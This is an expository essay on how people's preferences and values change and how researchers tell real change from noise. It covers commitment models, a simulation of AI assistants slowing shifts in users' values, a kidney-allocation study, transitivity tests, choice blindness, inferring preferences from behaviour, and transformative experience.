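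The rule holds the conditional attitudes fixed, a condition known as rigidity. In this case, moving must still add 1 to hiking weekends and take 2 from city ones. That could easily be false. If the woman has also come to enjoy the drive to the hills, living closer to them is worth less to her than before. Bradley (2005), in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, argues that rigidity can fail when a change in someone's beliefs gives her grounds to change her conditional beliefs too. He concludes that conditioning is a tool of judgement and not a valid rule of inference. In his later paper *The kinematics of belief and desire*, he treats changing one's preferences as making up one's mind, rather than as something that desires and information produce mechanically. On this view, the woman decides how much she now values the hills and uses the equations to work out what follows.

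These equations start from definite numbers, which people often don't have. Bradley models a person with unsettled attitudes as a group of "avatars", each with its own probabilities and desirabilities. Suppose Rory can't decide between a biology course and a sociology course. One avatar gives biology 10 and sociology 5, and another gives the reverse. She settles on biology by losing the avatar that favours sociology, and would regain it if she became unsure again. Strohmaier and Messerli think avatars are useful for modelling but doubt that people have them in their heads, since storing several complete sets of attitudes would be an extreme burden.

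Bradley has another rule for people who notice an option they had never considered. They should keep their old attitudes, conditional on the old list of options. Suppose Rory expects her college to offer one new course, and is 60% confident that it will be biology and 40% that it will be sociology. Then she hears that it might be linguistics, and gives that a probability of 50%. Her probabilities for biology and sociology should fall to 30% and 20%, so that if linguistics drops out, they return to 60% and 40%. Her desirabilities should behave the same way, so if she preferred biology to sociology by five points before, she should still do so.

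This doesn't determine how probable or desirable linguistics should seem to her. It also rules out a common kind of discovery. Hearing about linguistics might show Rory what she had wanted from sociology all along and make sociology look like a poor substitute. And a modeller can use the rule only for options they have already thought of.

In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff (2011) argues that Bradley's model is unrealistic, neglects an important mechanism of change, and has no measure of how similar one set of desirabilities is to another. Holding conditional attitudes fixed limits how much a person changes, but it doesn't guarantee that she changes as little as possible. Whether that counts against Bradley depends on whether people ought to change as little as they can.

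### Why one person changes and another does not

Paris and her friend Doyle prefer medicine to physics equally strongly, and both enrol in medicine. Early in the course, both see a patient die. Doyle switches to physics and Paris stays. Strohmaier and Messerli stipulate that the death taught neither of them anything relevant, since both already knew that patients die and roughly how it would feel. Hansson's and Bradley's rules could determine what else Doyle should change once he prefers physics, but they could not explain why he changed and Paris didn't.

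Strohmaier and Messerli explain the difference by commitment, which determines how hard a preference is to dislodge and is distinct from the preference's strength. A fickle lover may desperately want one person on Monday and another on Wednesday. Most people only weakly prefer $1,010 to $1,000, but reversing that preference might take a conversion to a religion of poverty.

In their model, an experience has two features: the preferences it suggests and an intensity. The patient's death suggests preferring physics to medicine, with an intensity of 7. An experience e changes someone's preferences if and only if

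I(e) ≥ min Σ com(R)

where I(e) is its intensity and com(R) is her commitment to a preference R. The sum covers every preference she would have to give up, and the minimum is over all the consistent rankings that include what the experience suggests. If she changes, she adopts the ranking with the lowest sum.

Doyle's commitment to preferring medicine is 6, and 7 is more than 6, so he changes. Paris's commitment is 8, so she doesn't.

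The other courses matter too. Suppose Doyle ranks biology between medicine and physics, with a commitment of 3 to preferring medicine to biology and 2 to preferring biology to physics. If he puts physics above medicine, he also has to reverse one of his preferences about biology. The ranking that overrides the least commitment is physics first, then medicine, then biology. It overrides 6 for medicine over physics and 2 for biology over physics, a total of 8, so an experience of intensity 7 no longer changes his ranking. It makes some sense for preferences to support each other in this way, but it also means that a modeller can change the prediction by listing more courses.

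The model treats each experience separately, so Doyle could have ten experiences of intensity 5 and remain exactly as committed as before. But people leave medicine after years of small disappointments. To represent that, we would need a rule for how commitments weaken over time. Strohmaier and Messerli leave open what determines commitments. They suggest personality, social pressure and institutions as possible influences, and wonder whether a good argument could strengthen a commitment.

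The model's usefulness depends on whether anyone can measure commitment independently. If a researcher knew only that Doyle left and Paris stayed, she could infer that Doyle's commitment was at most 7 and Paris's was more than 7. But she couldn't then use those figures to explain why Paris stayed, because she inferred them from Paris staying. She could predict that no later experience of intensity 7 or less would move Paris to physics. If one did, though, a defender of the model could reply that Paris's commitment had dropped in the meantime.

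A better test would measure both quantities in advance. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest estimating intensity by how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, and using surveys and studies of how stable people's preferences are. They admit that accurate measurement would be very difficult. For the inequality to work, distress and commitment must also be on the same scale, so that distress at a patient's death can be compared with Doyle's attachment to medicine. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a less demanding version with only high, medium and low levels, in which a medium experience can overturn a medium commitment but not a high one. Even this version requires a way to match levels of experience with levels of commitment, and until someone finds one, "commitment" is mostly a name for whatever makes preferences last.

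### Values that move with a society

The models so far cover one person at a time. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind simulate a population whose members influence each other. They wanted to know what might happen to people's values if everybody had a personal AI assistant that learned those values from past behaviour.

They represent a person's values as a point V in a space, which in most of their simulations has 60 dimensions. E is the point that works best under present social conditions, N is the average of the person's neighbours, and M is the assistant's model of her. At each step,

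new V = V + random exploration + s(N − V) + a(M − V) + k(E − V)

where s, a and k are the strengths of social influence, the assistant's influence and learning from experience. The assistant updates its model by moving M a fraction r of the way towards V.

Take a single dimension, and suppose a person's value is 0.5, the assistant's model of her is at 0, and conditions favour 1. The assistant's pull is 0.2, learning is 0.1 and the other terms are zero. Her new value is

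0.5 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.5) + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45

She has moved away from what conditions favour because the assistant's outdated picture of her influences her more than experience does. If r is 0.1, her value falls to about 0.42 after three steps, then begins to rise as the assistant catches up.

When conditions drift at a steady speed v, a single user ends up trailing behind them by a distance of

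(a + r) / (r · k) × v

At the default settings, with a and r at 0.1 and k at 0.05, she trails by 40 steps' worth of drift. Without the assistant she would trail by 20. Raising the assistant's pull to 0.5 increases the lag to 120 steps. Keeping the pull at 0.1 but making the assistant learn five times faster reduces it to 24. The gap between her and the assistant's model of her is v/r, which doesn't depend on the pull. If she judges the assistant by how well it matches her, she gets no warning when a stronger pull increases her lag. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

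Tomašev and colleagues also tested sudden changes. In simulations of 1,000 people with assistants, they moved the favoured values by 0.8 and measured how long average utility took to return to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took much longer when the assistant's pull was stronger, and recovery times rose sharply when the pull was above 0.25 and the assistant's learning rate was below 0.1. In another simulation, they moved the favoured values by 1.5. People with a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, but those with a pull of 0.5 stayed far from the new values and kept using their assistants, which the researchers describe as value lock-in.

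In the basic model, "lock-in" is often a slow recovery rather than a permanent state. If conditions stop changing, the assistant's model eventually catches up with the user, its pull disappears, and a user without social ties reaches the favoured values. The equations imply that, with the default learning rates, the gap remaining late in such a user's recovery shrinks by about 63% every 46 steps when the pull is 0.1, and every 128 steps when it is 0.5. The simulation with the larger shift ran for only 120 steps after the shift, too few to distinguish permanent lock-in from slow recovery. If conditions keep drifting, however, the lag never closes.

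Other people can also hold someone back. If one group does best at +1 and another at −1, very strong social influence draws both towards 0, which suits neither. When Tomašev and colleagues let social conditions respond to what people value, strong assistants slowed change in both those conditions and people's values.

The findings rest on strong assumptions. Everyone has an assistant, and all assistants and users share the same settings. Values move in proportion to distance, so nobody has a sudden conversion or reacts against an attempt to persuade them. "Utility" measures how close someone's values are to the ones that conditions favour, not whether they get what they want, so any failure to keep up counts as a loss. Tomašev and colleagues admit that an anchor to the past could protect people if society were moving in a harmful direction, such as towards weaker human rights, but their equations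 don't address whether a change is acceptable.

The size of the assistant's pull is also unknown. In a cited experiment, short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average. This is good evidence that AI systems can influence people, but the AI in the experiment moved people away from their earlier beliefs, whereas the assistants in the model pull them back. The simulations give a reason to look for this effect in real users, but they don't show that it exists.

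### If the rule itself can change

Each of these models holds something fixed: a weighing of reasons, a measure of disturbance, some conditional attitudes, a set of commitments or a rate of influence. But people might change in any of these respects. Paris may come to weigh mathematics differently, and someone easily swayed at fifteen may be stubborn at fifty.

Tomašev and colleagues take a step in this direction. To prevent lock-in, they let the assistant's pull vary. In one dimension, it changes at the rate

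−h · a · (V − E)² + g · (target − a)

so it weakens while the user is far from what conditions favour, and returns to a target level once she has caught up. The pull is no longer fixed, but h, g and the target are. We could let those vary as well, but then we would need another rule for them, with fixed numbers of its own.

We can stop this apparently endless regress by counting the pull as part of the situation that the rule describes. One fixed rule then covers the person's values, the assistant's model and the pull together. The same method works for any finite number of levels.

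A fixed rule for how someone's values change is so easy to find that its existence shows very little. Even a list of her values on each day of her life counts as one, just as any set of choices fits some ranking if each option's description includes the whole menu it was chosen from. A useful rule has to be much shorter than the history it describes, and someone has to be able to write it down before the changes happen.

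Whether values themselves are fixed under such a rule depends on what the rule keeps constant. The speed at which Paris learns from experience is a fact about her, not something she cares about, so it could stay the same while all her values changed. But if a weighing of reasons is a deeper preference, as Dietrich and List allow, then someone whose weighing never changes has a fixed ranking, and only the way she sees her options varies.

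Bradley avoids the regress by treating conditioning as a tool of judgement, not a rule that determines every change in attitude. On this view, a person can sometimes make up her mind in a way that her earlier attitudes and the rule do not settle, and the modeller then has to revise the model. But such a person looks just like one who follows an undiscovered rule. Suppose Paris finally leaves medicine at thirty, after an unremarkable week. Her commitment may have worn away, some property of the work may have stopped motivating her, or she may have thought it over and decided afresh. Her resignation letter is compatible with all three explanations, and we would need to know a good deal about her life in her twenties to tell them apart.

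## Telling a change of values from noise in the data

Anyone who explains why Paris's preferences changed is assuming that they did change. Her resignation leaves little doubt about that, but researchers usually work from people's answers to questions, and people often answer the same question differently because they are tired, distracted or nearly undecided. Suppose a woman prefers A to B, and picks A with probability 0.9 each time a researcher asks. If the researcher asks twice, the chance that her answers differ is

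0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

So she contradicts herself 18% of the time without any change in her values. If the options were so close that she picked each half the time, the rate would be 50%. A rule meant to describe how her values change would, if fitted to these answers, describe her slips instead.

### Choosing who gets the kidney

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six comparisons came up twice in every session, with the features in a new order each time to make them harder to recognise. The results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in at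 least three sessions.

On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. This is a different measure from the 18% above, which is how often two answers differ. A woman who picks A with probability 0.9 gives two different answers 18% of the time but departs from her usual answer only about 10% of the time. So people with fixed values and a steady tendency to make mistakes could have produced the whole range.

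People were least consistent on the hardest comparisons, in which each patient had several advantages over the other. Keswani and colleagues take this as a sign that the changed answers are more than random noise, because they vary with how people deliberate. But noise should also do most damage when a choice is close. Suppose someone gives each patient a score, and the probability that she picks A depends on A's lead d:

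P(A) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

She picks A 90% of the time when it leads by 2.2 and 60% of the time when it leads by 0.4. Two of her answers to the same comparison will therefore differ 18% of the time if it is the easy one and 48% of the time if it is the hard one, although she weighs the features the same way throughout.

The researchers also fitted a separate model of this kind to each person's answers in each session. They then checked how often a person's models from two sessions agreed about 10,000 random pairs of patients, after correcting for chance. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). This is better evidence of drift, because sixty noisy answers are enough to make two models disagree, but noise alone wouldn't make them disagree more after a longer gap. However, the correlation pools all the participants, so part of it could arise because people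 who left longer gaps were less consistent to begin with.

The researchers then divided people at the midpoint of each measure, so "unsteady" here means less steady than the typical participant:

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | Used few features and relied more and more on the main one |
| Steady | Unsteady | 49 | Began with more features, then narrowed in the same way |
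| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unsteady | Unsteady | 153 | Used many features and kept changing their weights |

The people in the last row look most like people whose values are changing, but they answered faster than the people in the row above, so they may just have been careless. The researchers measured how far someone's weights had moved by adding up the movement between sessions. This total can only grow, and it would grow even for someone who answered at random.

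Unsteady people were harder to predict. When the researchers trained a neural network on some of a person's answers and tested it on others, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers together, but this model made more errors than the individual networks in every group. Noise could explain these gaps, because nobody can correctly predict more than 90% of the choices of someone who picks A with probability 0.9. Errors that increase with time are harder to explain by noise. For people unsteady on both measures, networks trained on the first, third or fourth session made significantly more errors the further ahead they predicted. The trend for the second session fell just short of significance.

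The study lasted up to two weeks, and people who completed all five sessions took a little over eight days on average. It showed that one session gives an unreliable record of some people's judgements. It can't show how stable moral values are over a life, because it was too short for most of the experiences that might change them, such as raising a child or nursing a parent. The participants were also members of the public judging invented patients, and transplant doctors might be more consistent.

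### Separating drift from noise

A better test compares answers within a session with answers from different sessions. Suppose someone picks patient A with probability p in one session and q in another. Two answers from the same session differ with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), and two answers from different sessions differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The rate between sessions exceeds the average of the two rates within sessions by exactly

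(p − q)²

For example, if p is 0.9 and q is 0.6, her answers differ 18% of the time within one session and 48% within the other, an average of 33%. Between the sessions they differ 42% of the time. The excess of 9 percentage points is the square of the difference between p and q (0.3² = 0.09). If p and q are equal, there is no excess on average, however noisy her answers are.

The kidney study's design suits this test because the six repeated comparisons came up twice in each session, although Keswani and colleagues don't report the result. The test assumes that answers are independent. If people remember their earlier answer from the same session and repeat it, they will look too consistent within sessions, and researchers may mistake their lower consistency between sessions for drift.

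An excess between sessions shows that something changed, but it might have been the person's mood. If she slept badly before the second session, her answers should return to normal by the third. If her values have changed, her fifth session should resemble her fourth more than her first. A change of values should also affect related choices. Someone who has come to care more about dependent children should favour parents more in every comparison where the number of children differs, not just in one of the six repeated ones.

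Researchers could also ask people why they changed their answers. Keswani and colleagues think choices alone may never reveal why, and that future studies need to collect people's reasoning too.

### Circular choices

Noise can also make someone's preferences look circular. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of a student who lets his adviser choose between two meeting places at a time. Two thirds of the time she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. Her preferences seem to run in a circle, but she is just choosing whichever place is closer to where she is teaching that day:

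| Day | Closest | Next | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

She has a transitive ranking every day, and the circle appears only when the student adds up her choices across days.

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky published what became the standard evidence for circular (intransitive) preferences. He used five gambles, in which a larger prize always came with a smaller chance of winning. In later versions, the prizes ran from $28.00 with a 7 in 24 chance to $22.40 with an 11 in 24 chance. Tversky expected some people to ignore small differences in probability and take the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but to take the better chance when comparing the two extremes. He gave 18 students a pretest, kept the eight who chose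 in this way, and had them choose from each pair of gambles 20 times. He reported that five of the eight were significantly intransitive.

Tversky counted someone as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it at least half the time. By that standard the adviser is intransitive too. Regenwetter and colleagues test instead whether a person could have had some transitive ranking at every moment, even if the ranking varied. If so, any three options must satisfy

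P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

To see why, suppose a different adviser picks the alumni centre over the library, and the library over the coffee shop, 90% of the time each. She must have both preferences on at least 80% of days, and on those days transitivity requires her to prefer the alumni centre to the coffee shop. If she picks the alumni centre over the coffee shop only 70% of the time, no mixture of transitive rankings fits her choices, even though her majority choices aren't circular. The first adviser passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1.

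Six of Tversky's eight students broke at least one of these inequalities, but Regenwetter and colleagues found that only one did so by more than chance would explain, and another was borderline. They then ran the experiment on 18 new students without a pretest, using three sets of gambles. Of the 54 sets of choices, two broke the inequalities significantly, and both came from the same student. Regenwetter and colleagues concluded that there is little evidence that people's preferences are intransitive.

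Choices that fit transitive preferences can also fit intransitive ones. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) compared transitive models with models in which people compare gambles one feature at a time. For four of Tversky's eight students, models of both kinds passed the usual tests of fit. Across Tversky's study and four replications, a model that broke both Tversky's standard and the inequalities had the strongest support for 26 of 116 people (22%). In Regenwetter and colleagues' experiment, Ranyard and colleagues found strong support for a model that broke the inequalities for only one of 18 students.

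So most people's choices seem to fit transitive preferences that vary, while a minority may have truly circular ones, at least for gambles that Tversky designed to produce them. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports that, when tested with the same inequalities, the preferences of people with damage to part of the frontal lobe varied without being circular.

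Passing this test doesn't show that someone's values changed. Drift depends on the order of her choices, but the inequalities use only the proportion of times she chose each option, so shuffling her choices doesn't change the result. The adviser's ranking of places changes three times a week, even though she wants a short walk every day.

### Answers that asking creates

Asking people to explain their answers can produce reasons they didn't have before. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles, and others rated current controversies such as government surveillance of email. A lightly glued slip covered part of the first page. When people turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed statements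 with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted.

The experimenters then asked each person to read out and explain their answers to three statements, two of which had been reversed. People corrected just under half of the reversals, usually by saying that they must have misread the question. But 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once, according to three raters who didn't know the original view.

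Indifference doesn't seem to explain this. The undetected reversals moved people's answers by an average of 4.4 points on the scale. People with stronger views on a statement were more likely to notice a reversal, but those who had chosen 1 or 9 still missed about a third. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general noticed no more often than others.

A researcher who saw only the original rating and the later explanation would have found a clear change of answer and a coherent argument for the new view. She might well have recorded a change of values, even though the person had learned nothing new about surveillance. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that someone held a view before being asked to explain it. Participants did catch nearly half the reversals, so the result doesn't mean that people have no moral values.

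The experimenters told everyone about the trick at the end, so the study can't show whether the new views would have lasted. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that in other experiments of this type, people came within seconds to like the swapped-in option more.

The way an ordinary question is asked can affect the answer too. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. People's preferences can also depend on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or price them. Researchers can limit this problem by asking in several ways and giving more weight to preferences that stay the same each time.

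### What lasts for years

Someone can change their opinion about email surveillance without changing their values, because they may care about both privacy and safety throughout. Kanwal and Tran separate short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values such as security, achievement and benevolence. They cite research finding that the abstract values are relatively persistent, while hunger, arousal and scarcity can change what people want from one hour to the next.

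Much of that research compares societies or generations, but a society's average can stay the same when changes in its members' values cancel out. The average can also move when nobody's values change. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people form their core values under the conditions of their early lives, and that a society's values shift as new generations replace old ones. If he was right, sixty-year-olds in a survey might be more concerned with security than twenty-year-olds because of when they grew up rather than because they had aged.

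To tell these apart, researchers need panel studies, which question the same people for years. Even then they have to allow for noise. Suppose people's ratings of how much achievement matters to them correlate at 0.6 with their own ratings ten years earlier, and that when researchers repeat the questionnaire after a fortnight, the correlation is only 0.8. If the short-term shortfall is all noise, and the questionnaire is equally noisy both times, the correlation between people's real values is

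0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75

Some of the apparent change over the decade therefore came from unreliable measurement. But a high correlation doesn't show that nobody changed, because it mainly measures whether people kept their places relative to each other. If everyone's rating of achievement fell by two points, the correlation would still be perfect, so researchers have to check the averages as well.

Research suggests that some shifts are common. Kanwal and Tran describe findings that adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers, and that older people give more priority to close relationships. They also cite long-term studies in which adults tend to become more self-controlled. Personality traits aren't values, but a person who becomes more patient may well choose differently while valuing the same things.

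### Why behaviour alone is not enough

All these tests assume that people tend to choose what they value. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how much depends on such assumptions. It describes a person as a goal, which gives each action a score, and a planner, which turns the goal into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes.

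Suppose a man always drinks tea when he could have coffee. Perhaps his goal gives tea 1 and coffee 0, and he is a perfect maximiser, who always takes the action with the highest score. Or perhaps his goal is the exact opposite, giving tea −1 and coffee 0, and he is a perfect minimiser, who always takes the action with the lowest score. He drinks tea either way. In symbols, if a planner p with the goal R produces the behaviour π, and we define the reversed planner −p as doing with any goal what p would do with its opposite, then

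(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal. Any behaviour is compatible with any goal, because the planner, the process that turns goals into actions, could produce that behaviour whatever the goal. More observation doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

We can't settle the choice by preferring the simplest description, as scientists often do when theories fit the data equally well. A computer program that describes the maximiser needs only a couple of extra minus signs to describe the minimiser, so the two are about equally simple. Some absurd descriptions are also very simple, such as that the man wants to do exactly what he does at every moment and never makes a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any realistic description is more complex, because it has to specify how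 strongly each of his biases affects each choice, but they offer this as a conjecture and not a proof. Their results also depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, because a contrived one could make any description short.

The theorem applies to noise. Suppose someone gives the kidney to the patient with more children 90% of the time. Two explanations fit her choices equally well. She may favour patients with more children and slip 10% of the time, as we would naturally assume, or she may favour patients with fewer children and slip 90% of the time. We need a view about what she wants before we can call any of her choices a slip.

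Armstrong and Mindermann respond to their own result by pointing out that people judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and connect the need for them with the is–ought gap. Assuming that people usually choose what they prefer rules out the minimiser. A researcher who assumes that tired people make more mistakes has a reason to discount answers from the end of a long session.

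Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can narrow the possibilities further. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is stronger. She calls his bet, either because she wants the money and trusts her cards, or because she is attracted to Bob, wants him to win and trusts his confidence. We can't tell which from the call alone. If we could see that she had estimated her chances from the cards and called because they were good, we would conclude that she wanted the money. This is another advantage of treating preferences as mental states, but we would still need assumptions to identify which process in her brain was the estimate.

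People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais gambles. People gave different answers about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A modeller who treats the usual Allais choices as an error will infer different values from them than one who treats them as a reasonable dislike of missing out on certain money.

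Hardly anyone believes that people are perfect minimisers, so the theorem's simplest case is no practical obstacle. Choosing between two plausible accounts is harder. The most stable participants in the kidney study relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been getting tired and saving effort, or working out what mattered to them. The best guide to their values is their first session if they were getting tired, or their last if they were learning.

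## Choosing when your values will change

People can often foresee changes in their preferences. A couple thinking about having a baby may expect to care about different things once it arrives, and a student may expect to lose interest in politics by the time she is fifty. If they have to make a lasting choice now, they need to know whether to go by the preferences they have today or the ones they will have when they live with the results.

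### Predictable changes of mind

Suppose a woman can have a reward worth 10 to her on day 30 or one worth 15 on day 31. She is biased towards the present, so anything she gets today counts in full and anything she gets later counts for half. On day 1, the rewards count for 5 and 7.5, so she prefers to wait for the larger one. On day 30, she can have the smaller one immediately, so it counts for 10 while the larger still counts for 7.5, and she prefers the smaller. Her ranking has changed even though she has learned nothing new and has discounted the future by the same rule throughout.

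Impatience alone doesn't cause the reversal. If each day of delay took 10% off a reward's value, the larger reward would always count for 1.35 times as much as the smaller one, whether on day 1 or day 30. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) showed that, without further assumptions, only discounting at a constant rate guarantees that people will later want to follow the plans they make now.

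People who discount in other ways can respond to the problem differently:

- A naive chooser plans to wait for the 15 and assumes that she will. On day 30 she takes the 10.
- A sophisticated chooser predicts that she will take the 10, and considers only plans that she will actually carry out.
- A resolute chooser plans to wait, and on day 30 she waits because that was her plan.

A sophisticated chooser may be able to bind herself, for example by asking whoever is paying her to cancel the day 30 offer. On day 1, she values what she expects to receive at 5 if the offer stands and 7.5 if it is cancelled, so she would pay up to 2.5 that day to have it cancelled. If the fee were due on day 31, she would agree to pay up to 5, because she discounts the fee as well.

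If she can't bind herself, she ends up with the same 10 as the naive chooser. Foresight is more useful in a case devised by the economist Peter Hammond. A man would most like to try a drug once and stop. His second choice is never to try it, and his last is to become an addict. But he knows that if he tries it, he will want to keep taking it. A naive chooser tries it and becomes an addict, while a sophisticated one never tries it. A resolute chooser tries it once and stops, which is what he most wanted at the start.

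The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, but it is hard to explain why the man with the drug would stop once he wanted more. Either having a plan makes him want to stop, in which case his preferences don't reverse after all, or he acts against what he now wants most. The graduate choosing between law and music could let her earlier decisions settle her later ones without going against her preferences, because they permitted either choice. The man can't justify stopping that way. He can say only that people who keep to their plans tend to get more of what they want, which is a good reason to become resolute if he can.

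A trader could also exploit the naive chooser, who would pay a small fee on day 1 to swap the 10 for the 15 and another on day 30 to swap back. Pettigrew accepts that people whose preferences switch over time can be exploited this way, but denies that this makes them irrational.

### The Russian nobleman

Binding oneself against present bias or a drug seems like a remedy for weakness. In *Later selves and moral principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who binds himself because his ideals may fade. He is a socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years, and he means to give the land to the peasants. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having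 ceased to exist. Years later he loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

Someone who has received a promise can normally release the other person from it, unless something is clouding his judgement. A smoker who has made a friend promise not to give him cigarettes can't cancel the promise by begging for one, and Odysseus couldn't release his crew from theirs while he was tied to the mast. But Parfit asks us to suppose the middle-aged husband is thinking clearly. If his wife still feels bound, Parfit says, it is because she made her promise to the young man, and she regards her husband as a later self who has replaced him.

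This way of talking rests on Parfit's view that being the same person over time consists in connections of memory, character and intention, which can be stronger or weaker. He compares a person to a nation. Historians divide English history into Anglo-Saxon and medieval England when the connections between periods are weak enough, and the wife might divide her husband's life in the same way.

The view supports the young man less than it first appears to. Parfit also says the view makes it more plausible that people can bind only their present selves, which would leave a later self free of earlier commitments. If the husband really is someone new, he can ask why a stranger's ideals should decide what happens to his inheritance. The wife may have a duty to keep her promise, but that doesn't show that the young man was entitled to ask for it. His entitlement depends partly on whether giving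 land to peasants is a good idea. The case would feel quite different if he had been a young fanatic trying to stop himself from growing kinder.

### Paul on transformative experience

The nobleman knows what he is afraid of becoming. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people facing some of life's biggest decisions don't know even that much. She is interested in transformative experiences, which teach people something they could not have known beforehand and also change their core preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love for the first time. Paul's main example is having a first child. The argument of Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, has these steps:

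1. To choose rationally, a person has to give at least rough values to the outcomes of her options.
2. People usually decide whether to have a child by thinking about what it would be like for them.
3. Nobody can know what it is like to have a child of her own until she has one.
4. If she doesn't know what it would be like, she can't give it even a rough value.
5. So she can't rationally choose to have a child on this basis, and she can't rationally choose to remain childless on it either.

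Paul supports the third step with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has learned every physical fact about colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what red looks like. Paul adds that Mary couldn't have known beforehand whether seeing red would be joyful or terrifying. Paul thinks the exhaustion, hormones and attachment that come with a first child are just as new to a parent, and that looking after other people's children is no substitute for having one's own.

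Paul doesn't say that having children is irrational. People once had children to get an heir or more workers for the farm, and her argument doesn't apply to those reasons.

She also considers rules for choosing when the probabilities are unknown. A cautious diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can compare the worst result of each order and choose steak because bad seafood would be worse than dull steak. But this requires some idea of how bad each result would be. A visitor to Australia who has never eaten anything like Vegemite has no such idea, and Paul thinks prospective parents don't either.

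Someone could instead ignore her imagination and go by surveys of how happy parents are. According to Paul, the surveys were mixed, but many found parents no happier than other people, or less happy. A woman who had always expected a child to make her happy would then have to stay childless because of an average. If the surveys had come out the other way, a woman who had always expected to be miserable as a mother would have to have a child. Paul finds both results bizarre. They would be less bizarre if researchers could say which kinds of people enjoy parenthood, but she says such research was still at an early stage.

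In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul suggests that people can choose based on what they would discover. Mathony and Messerli (2022) explain in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* that, for Paul, an experience can be valuable for what it teaches, even if it makes someone less happy. A couple can then ask whether they want to find out what they would be like as parents or would rather keep the life they know.

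People can often answer that question, but the answer doesn't settle what to do. The couple still have to weigh the discovery against sleep, money and their careers. If they can't estimate the value of parenthood, it is hard to see how they could estimate the value of finding out about it. Wanting to find out is also an odd reason to create a child, because the child has to live with the result.

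### Replies to Paul

The fourth step is the weakest. Hardly anyone knows what it is like to be bitten by a shark, but everyone knows that it would be bad. *Expecting the Unexpected*, a reply to Paul from 2015, argues that new experiences resemble familiar ones, and that the resemblance often gives people enough partial knowledge to assign probabilities to how desirable they would find the new one. For example, a woman who helped to bring up her younger brother might think there is a 60% chance that parenthood would be worth 8 to her and a 40% chance that it would be worth −2. Its expected value is

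0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × (−2) = 4

If a childless life is worth 3, she should have a child. She doesn't need to know in advance exactly how it would feel.

Other people's testimony can help too, and according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some scholars think it can be enough for a rational choice. A friend with similar tastes can tell you that a film is worth seeing without conveying what it is like to watch it. Paul answers that people don't know which of their similarities to their friends matter for parenthood. That is a good reason to be very uncertain, but decision theory can still use a very uncertain estimate.

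We might also reject the second step, since a couple may want to raise a child whatever it feels like, or may decide against it because they have promised to look after an ailing parent. Paul replies that the experience could be so good or so bad that it outweighs every other consideration. But that is true only for people who give the experience that much weight, and someone who sees raising a child mainly as a commitment may not.

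Mathony and Messerli tested Paul's claim against evidence about how well people predict their own happiness. In most of the studies they describe, some people predict how happy they will be after an event, and others report how happy they are once it has happened. Some of the events are transformative, like a diagnosis of serious illness, and others are ordinary, like a football match. If transformation made the future especially hard to imagine, people's predictions should be less accurate for transformative events than for ordinary ones.

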